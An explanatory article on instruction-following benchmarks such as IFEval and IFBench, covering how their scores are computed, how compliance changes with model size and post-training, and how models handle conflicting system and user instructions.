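# How compliance with checkable instructions changes with model size and training

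## What is a verifiable-constraint benchmark, and how is it scored?

A verifiable constraint is a requirement on a piece of writing that a short program can check, such as fewer than 300 words, no commas, exactly four bullet points, or the word "fiesta" at least twice. A verifiable-constraint benchmark is a fixed set of prompts containing such constraints, plus the programs that check them. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how reliably a language model follows instructions. They send each prompt to the model, run the checks on the responses, and report the share that pass.

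The best-known benchmark of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google released in November 2023 in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They called each requirement a "verifiable instruction", and many later papers also use the word "instruction". "Constraint" is clearer, because the whole prompt is an instruction too. The check covers only the constraint, so a 450-word blog post about sleep passes "at least 400 words" whether or not its advice is good.

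### Why use a program?

Zhou and colleagues argued that having people judge whether a model followed an instruction is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that for an instruction like "write with a funny tone" nobody can say exactly what counts as following it. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 22 college students, gave them a tutorial and an exam, and had two of them judge each response constraint by constraint. Their first-round agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a third person settled the differences. Some of the constraints concerned style or situation, on which people can be expected to disagree.

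The cheap alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. It can handle any constraint that can be put into words, but it makes mistakes, including some on constraints that a program checks correctly. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, assembled 820 responses, 429 of which broke their instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given a plain grading prompt with two worked examples, passed 347 of those 429. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. A more elaborate, automatically tuned prompt cut the wrongful passes to 41, but the judge then failed 173 responses that had followed their instructions. GPT-4.1 did much better when it wrote a small checking program for each countable constraint and used its own judgement only for tone and topic. That method produced 23 wrongful passes and 18 wrongful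 failures.

Newer judges look better in some tests. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that four open-weight models gave wrong verdicts on about 5 to 8% of single constraints. These judges also erred in the opposite direction, failing 9 to 15% of compliant answers but passing fewer than 2% of violating ones. The test material probably explains the difference. Canaverde and colleagues had models break each constraint on purpose, which tends to produce blatant violations, while many of the violations in Su and colleagues' test were near misses, such as a text with the right tone and topic but slightly the wrong length.

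Near misses are common. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, give the example of a prompt that forbids the letter "e" and a response that includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." One line of code can detect that violation. The LLM judges they tested could score well overall and still be less reliable on violated or partly met constraints, and the more accurate judges were not always more consistent. Even the best judge that Wen and colleagues tried, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, was worse than the human graders at spotting violations, with an F1 score of 0.68 against their 0.74. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flagged violations that were real.

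### IFEval's constraints and prompts

COLLIE used code to check writing before IFEval did. It builds constraints from a formal grammar and translates them into natural language. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) begin with COLLIE when they survey 36 instruction-following benchmarks in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, but they credit IFEval with the first broad catalogue of code-checkable constraints. IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups. Zhou and colleagues picked these types because they thought them easy to verify or common in real use.

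| Group | Types | What the constraints require |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include, avoid or repeat given words; use a given letter a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Respond only in a named language |
| Length | 4 | A number of words, sentences or paragraphs; a set first word for one paragraph |
| Detectable content | 2 | A postscript; placeholders in square brackets |
| Detectable format | 6 | Bullet points, a title, highlighted or labelled sections, JSON (a structured data format), one of several fixed answers |
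| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering; give two different responses |
| Letter case | 3 | All capitals, all lowercase, or a set number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | 2 | A fixed closing phrase; quotation marks around the whole response |
| Punctuation | 1 | No commas |

To turn this catalogue into a test, Zhou and colleagues first appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt, such as "write an essay". Randomly chosen constraints can clash (five paragraphs in under 20 words), so they used a language model, shown a few examples, to identify illogical combinations, and removed those. If every prompt states a constraint in the same words, a model may have learned the phrasing and not the requirement, so they used the same technique to reword the prompts for variety. Finally, they read and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541.

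Each prompt has a label that the checking program uses to check the response. If the prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well, the label gives the constraint type (number of words) and two arguments, the relation "at least" and the number 400. The program counts the words in the response and returns true if there are at least 400 and false otherwise. It does not interpret the prompt's wording, so if the wording and the label disagree, it scores the response by the label.

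### Strict and loose scoring

Under strict scoring, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Suppose a prompt tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model writes `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. The double asterisks make the sentence bold in markdown, the plain-text formatting code that chatbots use, but they also interrupt the phrase, so the program returns false. Most readers would call that a false negative. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives another example, in which an otherwise valid JSON answer fails because the model put "Sure, here is the answer:" in front of it.

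Zhou and colleagues therefore added loose scoring. It uses three transformations of the response:

1. remove markdown's asterisks;
2. remove the first line, in case it is a greeting like the one above;
3. remove the last line, in case it is something like "Hope it helps."

Each can be applied or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of every response, including the untouched original. A constraint counts as met if the program returns true on any of the eight:

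loose(response, constraint) = true if strict(version *t* of the response, constraint) = true for at least one *t* from 1 to 8.

Loose scoring produces some false positives. Suppose the limit is 100 words and the response has 105, eight of them in the first line. Without that line, 97 words remain, so the response passes even though the user received 105. That may be fair if the line was a greeting, but the program also deletes it if it was the opening sentence of the answer. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat loose scoring as a complement to strict scoring and report both.

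Loose scoring tries the eight versions of a response separately for each constraint, so two constraints can pass on different versions. One IFEval prompt, which Dong and colleagues list as impossible, asks for a story plot without commas but also tells the model to begin by repeating the request, which contains a comma. No response can satisfy both constraints under strict scoring. A response can pass both under loose scoring if the repeated request fills the first line, because the repetition check passes on the original and the comma check passes on the version without its first line.

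### Counting constraints or counting prompts

Each check returns true or false, and there are two ways to combine the results. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints in the benchmark that pass. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which every constraint passes.

Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, an implementation of the benchmark from a collection hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows a real prompt for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with three constraints: at least 300 words, no commas, and at least three highlighted sections. Suppose a model writes 340 words and highlights three sections but uses a comma. The three checks return true, false, and true, so the response scores 2 out of 3 (66.7%) at constraint level and 0 at prompt level.

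If we add a second prompt with a single constraint and the model meets it, constraint-level accuracy over the two prompts is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and prompt-level accuracy is 1 out of 2, or 50%. Loose scoring gives the same results here because removing the first or last line does not remove the comma. If the only comma had been in an opening line such as "Sure, here is the summary:", the first response would have scored 3 out of 3 under loose scoring and passed at prompt level.

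Combining the two ways of checking with the two ways of counting gives four scores. Zhou and colleagues reported all four for OpenAI's GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using responses they collected between August and November 2023.

| Metric | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Constraint-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
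| Constraint-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

In prompts, the first row means that GPT-4 met every constraint on 416 of the 541 and PaLM 2 S on 233. Zhou and colleagues caution that the two models differ greatly in size and are not directly comparable. Still, in late 2023 one of the strongest models available failed almost a quarter of these simple requests. (By 2025 GPT-5 had reached 95.9% in a test by Dong and colleagues.)

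### One name, several numbers

The choice of metric changes GPT-4's score by more than 8 points and PaLM 2 S's by 16. This makes scores hard to compare, because people often use different metrics and label the result only "IFEval".

Comparing IFEval figures can mislead when they use different metrics. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 48.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is the average of all four IFEval scores. That is almost 3 points below PaLM 2 S's average of 51.2, but it appears to be 5 points ahead when compared with the 43.07% usually quoted for PaLM 2 S.

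Evaluation toolkits and papers have no settled convention for which score to report. Inspect Evals also uses the four-way average as its headline figure, while EvalScope, another evaluation toolkit, uses prompt-level strict accuracy as its primary metric. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* also reports prompt-level strict accuracy, but labels it only "accuracy". The *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives GPT-4o 88.4 on loose scoring and 83.7 on strict, a 4.7-point gap that is as large as many of the improvements developers announce. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting how strongly a model adheres to an instruction, uses prompt-level strict accuracy in one table and constraint-level strict accuracy in another.

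Scores reported under the same full metric name are sometimes still not comparable. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, uses IFEval's terms for its own test but adds a rule that a response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, regardless of how many constraints it meets. The rule is sensible, but it makes the scores incomparable with anyone else's. A difference between two published scores is meaningful only if both use the same metric, strictness and additional rules.

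### How much of a difference is noise?

IFEval's 541 prompts are a sample of the possible prompts of this kind, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model's true pass rate is *p* and the benchmark has *n* prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 541, that is √(0.09/541), or about 0.0129. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the measured score will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points, or 14 prompts, of the true one.

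The interval is wider in the middle of the scale (about 3.6 points either way for GPT-4's 76.89%) and narrower near the top. If two models each scored around 90% on separate sets of prompts, the interval on the difference between their scores would be about 3.6 points either way. Using the same prompts for both models, as the benchmark does, usually narrows that interval by an amount that depends on how often they fail the same prompts. Even then, a 1-point lead near 90% is weak evidence that one model is better.

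Constraints on the same response are not independent, because a model that misreads a prompt may break all of its constraints at once. There are more constraints than prompts, so counting each constraint as an independent sample makes the standard error of a constraint-level score look too small. Inspect Evals corrects for this by clustering constraints by prompt when it computes the standard error.

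Chance also affects scores because most models choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. Dong and colleagues ran each IFEval prompt ten times. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with a standard accuracy of 92.1%, passed all ten attempts on only 85.6% of prompts. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 73.0% and 53.0%.

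### The floor and the faults

A model that ignored every constraint would still be likely to score above zero, because some constraints match what it would do unasked. When *DIAL* left the constraint out of the prompt and ran the check anyway, about 10% of IFEval prompts still passed at prompt-level strict. For example, one prompt calls for fewer than 487 words on who built the first artificial ice rink, and another calls for at least four sentences on a technical procedure. To screen for this in their own benchmark, Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if at least 70% of responses broke it when it wasn't requested.

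Even a perfectly obedient model would score below 100%, because some prompts are flawed. Dong and colleagues revised 49 of the 541 prompts. Most of the repairs are small. In 29 cases, the prompt required all capitals or all lowercase without saying that the response had to be in English, which the checker assumes. Eleven prompts, 2% of the benchmark, have more serious errors. Five contradict their own labels. For example, one asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but under its label, the program accepts only responses with fewer than six. The other six combine requirements that no text can meet. A model that does what the user says fails all eleven under strict scoring.

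Checking code can also have ordinary bugs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes an audit of its own checker, which had recorded 223,643 failed checks. The researchers had an LLM judge re-examine small samples of near misses, then confirmed its findings by hand. One bug, which made the program read the first answer tag in a response instead of the last, had affected at least 7,581 scored rows. The audit sampled only failures, so it could not have found responses that passed by mistake. A deterministic program gives the same result every time, even when that result is wrong, but its advantage over an LLM judge is that somebody can find the faulty line and fix it.

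### From grading to training

Developers can also use the same checks to train a model. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training is all the training after that, and it aims to make the model useful and obedient. Three kinds of post-training matter for compliance with constraints. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass.

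IFEval's checker can be used in the last method without modification. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a model with 32 billion parameters, describes running the checker in strict mode and giving a reward of 1 if the response meets every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The summary of Raymond III's life would receive 0 because of its one stray comma.

The report's sample of the checker's input has a familiar flaw, a mismatch between the prompt and its label. The prompt asks for tips on managing stress with "at least 3 bullet points" in fewer than 100 words. The label for the bullet points holds only the number 3, and IFEval's catalogue defines that type of constraint as requiring exactly the number given. If the checker uses that definition, a model that gives four short bulleted tips gets no reward, even though it followed the prompt.

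## Do larger models comply better?

Within one family of models, the larger ones usually satisfy more verifiable constraints. Most of the gain comes below about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, the usual measure of size). Above that, the gain is small and sometimes disappears. We learn little about the effect of size by comparing a small model from one company with a large model from another, because their training differs too. It is better to compare models of the same family and generation, scored by the same evaluator.

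In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's 2024 model family, as baselines for a training method. On IFEval's prompt-level strict accuracy, the model with 7 billion parameters (7B) scored 72.64% (393 of 541 prompts), the 32B model 79.48% (430) and the 72B model 84.10% (455). From 7B to 72B, which is about 3.4 doublings in size, accuracy rose by an average of about 3.4 points per doubling.

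They also ran FollowBench, which adds constraints to a request one at a time, up to five. The 72B model beat the 7B model by 10.8 points with one constraint (77.0% against 66.2%) and by 17.9 points with five (56.5% against 38.6%), so size helped more when there were more constraints.

### The size ladders

Three sizes are too few to show a curve's shape. Technical reports and model cards cover more sizes, but their scores are comparable only if the same evaluator produced them. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B, for example, scores 91.1 on IFEval in Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), 77.1 in Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and 62.1 in the Allen Institute for AI's report *Olmo 3* (2025). That 29-point spread is larger than most of the size effects in this section.

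The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) uses prompt-level strict accuracy, as its predecessor does, and also rescores some of Google's models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) labels its figures only "IFEval". They are almost certainly not prompt-level strict accuracy, because the largest model scores 98.9%, and IFEval's eleven faulty prompts limit a model that follows every instruction to about 98.0% on that metric.

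The scores for Qwen3.5, the 2026 generation, come from Qwen's model cards for the middle sizes, an Alibaba Cloud post for the largest model, and AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B*, a copied model card, for the smallest two. These sources also label the metric only "IFEval". But the copied card lists the same scores for Qwen3-1.7B as the Qwen3 report, 68.2 and 72.5, so the metric is probably prompt-level strict.

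| Family | Metric | IFEval score by size (%) | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Prompt-level strict | 0.5B: 14.6; 1.5B: 29.0; 7B: 54.7; 72B: 77.6 | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5 | Prompt-level strict | 0.5B: 27.9; 1.5B: 42.5; 3B: 58.2; 7B: 71.2; 14B: 81.0; 32B: 79.5; 72B: 84.1 | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Llama 3.1 | Prompt-level strict | 8B: 75.9; 70B: 83.6; 405B: 86.0 | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
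| Gemma 2 | Prompt-level strict | 2B: 51.0; 9B: 70.1; 27B: 77.1 | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 3 | Prompt-level strict | 1B: 54.5; 12B: 80.2; 27B: 80.6 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 3 | "IFEval" | 1B: 80.2; 4B: 90.2; 12B: 88.9; 27B: 90.4 | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | Prompt-level strict | 0.6B: 54.5; 1.7B: 68.2; 4B: 81.2; 8B: 83.0; 14B: 84.8; 32B: 83.2; 30B-A3B: 83.7; 235B-A22B: 83.2 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
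| Qwen3, reasoning on | Prompt-level strict | 0.6B: 59.2; 1.7B: 72.5; 4B: 81.9; 8B: 85.0; 14B: 85.4; 32B: 85.0; 30B-A3B: 86.5; 235B-A22B: 83.4 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5, reasoning on | "IFEval", probably prompt-level strict | 0.8B: 44.0; 2B: 78.6; 4B: 89.8; 9B: 91.5; 27B: 95.0; 35B-A3B: 91.9; 122B-A10B: 93.4; 397B-A17B: 92.6 | AlphaNeural, Qwen, Alibaba Cloud |
| Gemma 4, reasoning on | "IFEval" | 2.3B: 94.6; 4.5B: 96.7; 12B: 97.2; 26B-A4B: 98.5; 31B: 98.9 | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |

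A name such as "35B-A3B" marks a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. This one has 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time. The other models are dense, meaning all their parameters are always active.

### Steep at first, then nearly flat

Qwen2.5's score rises 53 points from 0.5B to 14B, or about 11 points per doubling in size. From 14B to 72B it rises 3.1 points, or about 1.3 per doubling. The 32B model scores below the 14B model, but only by eight prompts, which is well within the noise. On Alibaba's in-house test of instruction following, scores rise with each size from 7B to 72B (70.0, 74.2, 76.8 and 82.7).

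In Qwen3 the bend comes earlier. With reasoning off, scores rise by almost 10 points per doubling from 0.6B to 4B, then by less than 1 point per doubling from 4B to 32B. The 235B-A22B model, the largest in the family, scores the same as the 32B model and 1.6 points below the 14B model. Reasoning shifts the ladder up a little and leaves the flat part flat. (On MathIF, which attaches constraints to mathematics problems, Qwen3's ladder is uneven too.)

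Meta's Llama 3.1 gains 7.7 points from 8B to 70B, but only 2.4 more from 70B to 405B. In Google's own figures, Gemma 3's scores barely change from 4B upward. A lenient metric could explain this, but Alibaba used stricter scoring and also found almost no difference between the 12B and 27B Gemma models, which both scored around 80%.

Google's and Alibaba's scores differ much more for small models. Gemma 3 1B scores 80.2 in Google's evaluation and 54.5 in Alibaba's, a gap of almost 26 points, while the gap for the 27B model is about 10. Size therefore looks much less important among small models in Google's results than in Alibaba's. Something besides the choice of metric, perhaps the sampling settings, probably contributes to the gap, because the four standard IFEval metrics differed by at most 16 points for PaLM 2 S.

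Newer generations tend to gain fewer points as model size increases above about 7B parameters. Qwen2 gained 22.9 points between 7B and 72B, and Qwen2.5 gained 12.9 over the same range. Qwen3 gained 0.2 points between 8B and 32B.

### A weaker effect or a lower ceiling?

A curve can flatten because extra size no longer makes the models much more reliable, but it may also flatten because scores are already so high that further improvement looks small. A model that goes from 95% to 97.5% gains only 2.5 points but fails half as often.

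Comparing log-odds instead of percentages is one way to separate the two. If a model passes a share *p* of the prompts, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. A rise from 50% to 60% takes that ratio from 1 to 1.5, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds. At 95%, the same addition raises the score only to 96.6%. If size had a constant effect on the log-odds, they would keep rising steadily even as the percentages levelled off.

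The next table applies this to the larger models in each family. The calculation divides the change in compliance between two dense models from the same family by the number of doublings in size between them.

| Family | Sizes compared | Points per doubling | Log-odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 7B to 72B | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B to 72B | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 8B to 32B | 0.1 | 0.01 |
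| Qwen3.5, reasoning on | 9B to 27B | 2.2 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2, strict | 9B to 27B | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3, strict | 12B to 27B | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning on | 12B to 31B | 1.2 | 0.70 |

Sampling noise makes these slopes uncertain by roughly ±0.1 for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, ±0.2 for Gemma 2 and Qwen3, ±0.3 for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, and ±0.7 for Gemma 4. For Gemma 4, the whole difference comes from a handful of prompts.

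The ceiling does not explain why Qwen3's scores level off as size increases. The slope is close to zero in log-odds as well, and the scores level off at about 83%, while OpenAI's o1 scores 92.6% in the same report. Qwen3's scores also level off on Multi-IF, a harder test that extends IFEval to multi-turn conversations in eight languages. The 8B, 14B, 32B and 235B-A22B models score 69.2, 72.9, 70.7 and 70.2 on it with reasoning off. Gemma 3 looks similar, but the evidence is weaker because there are only two sizes and the margin of error is wide.

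In the 2026 generation, larger models fail less often. Qwen3.5's score rises by only 3.5 points from 9B to 27B, but that cuts its failure rate by about 40%, from 8.5% to 5.0%. Gemma 4's failure rate falls from 5.4% for the smallest model to 1.1% for the largest dense one, a drop of about a third with each doubling in size.

IFBench, a later benchmark made of constraint types that IFEval lacks, provides a check on this because scores on it are much lower. Between 2.3B and 31B, Gemma 4 rises from 38 to 76 on IFBench but gains only 4.3 points on IFEval. In log-odds, both gains are 1.64. Such a close match must be partly luck, but Qwen3.5 shows a similar one, with log-odds rising by 0.77 on IFEval and 0.81 on IFBench between 4B and 27B. In these two families, size still matters, and IFEval scores flatten near the top mostly because too few failures remain to show its effect clearly.

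The gain from model size also levels off on IFBench. Gemma 4 jumps from 44 at 4.5B to 74 at 12B, then ends at 76. Qwen3.5 scores 76.5 at both 27B and 397B-A17B. Because two families from different companies level off at about the same score, some of this may be a practical ceiling in IFBench itself.

Total parameter count is also a poor guide to compliance when mixture-of-experts models are included. Qwen3.5's 397B-A17B model has almost 15 times as many parameters as the dense 27B model, but fewer active ones, and scores 2.4 points lower on IFEval, a difference of about 13 prompts. Within this family, active parameter count is a better guide on IFEval but not on IFBench, where the 35B-A3B model (70.2) easily beats the dense 9B model (64.5).

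*Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares model sizes on a test that leaves more room for scores to improve, and the largest model does score highest. Models answer questions about videos while following up to 15 constraints, some checked by a program and others by an LLM judge. On requests with a single task, Qwen3.5-4B did the task and met every constraint in 22.0% of responses, the 27B model in 29.1% and the 397B-A17B model in 36.5%, all with reasoning off. The larger models may have scored higher partly because they understand the videos better. The judge was also the 397B-A17B model itself, although Liu and colleagues found consistent trends with a smaller judge.

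### When instructions conflict

In all these tests, the prompt has one author with one set of requirements, but deployed models often receive instructions from several sources. A developer writes a system message that sets standing rules for the model, and then a user types a request that may contradict it. When the two conflict, the model has to follow one instruction over the other.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples of this kind. The intended order of priority is system message, user message, earlier conversation, and then the output of tools such as web search. Each of the nine tasks has three versions. In the reference version, everything is in one user message. In the aligned version, the instructions come from different sources but agree. In the conflict version, a lower-priority source contains an incompatible instruction, and the model gets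 credit only for following the higher-priority one.

Zhang and colleagues adapted one task from IFEval by moving the formatting constraints into the system message and writing user messages with incompatible formatting instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 85.6% in the aligned version to 49.5% in the conflict version, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82.9% to 14.3%.

Averaged over the tasks, the larger model in a family did better in all three versions. But the gap between the aligned and conflict versions widened with size in most families, except GPT and Qwen2. GPT-4o mini scored 44.3% on conflicts and GPT-4o scored 70.0%, while their reference scores were only about 2 points apart. Claude 3 Haiku, the smaller of the two Anthropic models tested, handled conflicts better than Claude 3 Sonnet on five of the nine tasks.

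Score differences can be compressed near the bottom of the scale as well as near the top, so a widening gap in points is weak evidence when conflict scores are very low. The Claude result does not have this problem because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

In 87% of their failures on formatting conflicts, models followed the lower-priority instruction and ignored the higher-priority one. A larger model that is better at doing what the latest message asks could therefore score lower. Following the right instruction seems to depend more on specific training than on size, and Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI's training on instruction priority probably explains GPT-4o's lead. Stating the order of priority in the prompt hardly helped, raising Llama-3.1-70B's average on conflicts from 14.0% to 17.1%.

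*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests, in two languages, whether models follow requests that go against conventions they learned in training. Larger models had higher overall scores than smaller ones from the same family. In one language, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.2% with reasoning and 40.3% without, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 49.2% and 30.4%. With reasoning, though, the smaller model scored higher on three of the eight kinds of request in that language and on one of the eight in the other.

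Video-IFBench (2026) includes a related test, in which prompts contain several nested conditional instructions and only one applies to the video. The model must find and follow that one. Like conflicts of authority, these prompts require choosing between instructions. From 8B to 235B-A22B, the Qwen3-VL family improved from 23.5% to 31.9% on single-task requests but fell from 8.5% to 6.0% on nested ones. From 4.5B to 31B, Gemma 4 improved on both, from 22.1% to 43.0% on single-task requests and from 3.8% to 10.0% on nested ones, and the two gains are about equal in log-odds. So larger models are sometimes better at choosing the right instruction, and the difference between the families again suggests that training matters.

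### What a size ladder cannot show

Comparing models in a ladder of sizes would isolate the effect of size only if the developer trained them all in the same way. Developers seldom do, because they want to make each model as good as possible for its cost.

Qwen3 is the clearest example. Alibaba put its flagship models through four stages of post-training, but used distillation for the dense models up to 14B and the 30B-A3B model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The students first trained on answers written by the teachers. Then they wrote their own answers and trained to bring their word-by-word probabilities closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

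This may be why Qwen3's scores vary so little with model size. If an 8B student copies a 32B teacher well, the two will get similar scores, even if an 8B model trained without a teacher would have done much worse. The similar scores would then show that compliance with simple constraints is easy to copy into a small model, but size may still have mattered for learning it in the first place.

If a developer gives its largest model more post-training, the ladder will instead overstate the effect of size. Architecture can also differ within a model family. Gemma 4 12B, for example, processes images and audio without the separate encoders that the other sizes use, and Google trained it from scratch with that design.

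Comparisons between models of similar size suggest how large such effects could be. *Olmo 3* reports IFEval scores under one evaluator for seven models between 27B and 32B. The scores range from 62.1 for Gemma 2 27B to 88.8 for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a difference of 26.7 points. Qwen2.5 gains about as much between 3B and 72B. Apertus 70B, more than twice the size of most of the seven, scores 70.4, below all of them except Gemma 2.

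Guo and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They gave Qwen2.5's 7B and 32B models the same additional training, with the same data and judge. The gap between the two shrank from 6.8 points to 3.7. Much of this is because percentage-point gaps compress as scores approach 100%. In log-odds, the gap shrank only from 0.38 to 0.30, so the larger model kept most of its advantage. But the trained 7B model reached 83.73%, almost level with the 72B model without the additional training. *STAIF* (2026) also reports that an 8B model matched Google's Gemini 2.5 on IFEval after targeted training.

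Even this experiment began with models that Alibaba had already post-trained, possibly in different ways. A clean test would start with base models of several sizes, trained only to predict text, and give them all the same post-training.

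## What does post-training add?

The reverse comparison, in which the base model stays the same and the post-training changes, is easier to find. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 8B from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and released a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) compared these checkpoints in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, using IFEval and their new benchmark, IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types. They also trained the DPO checkpoint further with their own RLVR run on constraints alone.

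| Checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Released model (SFT, DPO, then RLVR on mathematics and constraints) | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then RLVR on constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 |

The last two rows are alternatives, since both start from the DPO checkpoint. DPO added 8.3 points on IFEval, and RLVR on constraints added another 11.1. On IFBench, the same RLVR training added 19.1 points, about four times as much as DPO. The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables list that score for a different model.

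The IFEval figures are probably prompt-level loose scores. *Tulu 3* (2024), the institute's report on the model, labels the metric "strict" in its results but "loose" in its description of the tests. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) rescored the released model in *VERIF* and got 79.7 strict and 82.8 loose. The loose score is much closer to 82.4.

Pyatkin and colleagues give no score for the base model because it has no chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 26.1% loose and 24.6% strict for Llama 3 8B, the base model's close predecessor. If the Llama 3.1 base model would score similarly, SFT added about 47 of the 66 points between it and the best checkpoint.

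### What the examples contain

SFT does not always improve compliance. Dong, Lu and colleagues also trained base models on ShareGPT, a collection of people's ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. On the strict metric, Llama 3 8B fell from 24.6% to 23.7% and Qwen2-7B from 37.7% to 30.9%.

Training examples that contain constraints improve compliance much more than ordinary chats do. While choosing training data for *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute started with 100,000 reasoning examples, which gave a test model an IFEval score of 35.7. Adding as many as 100,000 ordinary chats raised the score to 48.8, while adding as many as 100,000 prompts with explicit constraints raised it to 70.4. Content seems to matter more than quantity in general instruction data too. Han and Huang (2026) found in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* that training on a well-chosen tenth of a dataset usually produced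 a model that scored higher on general benchmarks than training on all of it did.

In 2024, Dong, Lu and colleagues introduced AutoIF, which produces training examples with constraints in bulk. People write a few seed constraints, and a language model adds more, each with a checking function and test cases. AutoIF keeps a constraint if its function runs, passes most of the test cases, and doesn't contradict the constraint when the model translates the code back into words. The model then answers real user queries with these constraints attached, and the functions check the answers. Passing answers are used for SFT, and pairs of passing and failing answers are used for DPO.

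The results depended heavily on which model generated the training data. SFT and repeated rounds of DPO raised Qwen2-7B's prompt-level loose score from 43.6% to only 46.6% with data from Qwen2-72B, but to 59.5% with data from GPT-4. GPT-4 also produced more usable data, but that was probably not the main reason for the higher score, because the score still reached nearly 55% with a sixty-fourth of GPT-4's DPO data.

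### How RLVR on constraints works

AutoIF uses the checking programs to select training data. RLVR uses them during training, on answers that the model has just written. Pyatkin and colleagues' version has six steps:

1. Pick a request at random from a public SFT dataset.
2. Append between one and six constraints from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new training types, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations.
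3. Have the model write 16 answers.
4. Run the checking program for each constraint on each answer.
5. Add up the results to get a reward for each answer.
6. Update the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and answers with below-average rewards become less likely.

The process then repeats with new prompts. A run of 2,000 updates took about a day on eight GPUs. The reward in step 5 is

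reward = *v*₁*m*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*m*₂*w*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*m*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of constraints, *v* is the result of each check (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and *m* and *w* are a multiplier and a weight that the developers choose. If these are all 1, the reward is simply the number of constraints that the answer meets.

Step 6 uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It converts each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

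advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant).

Suppose a prompt has three constraints, and four answers meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and the two answers with average scores have no effect.

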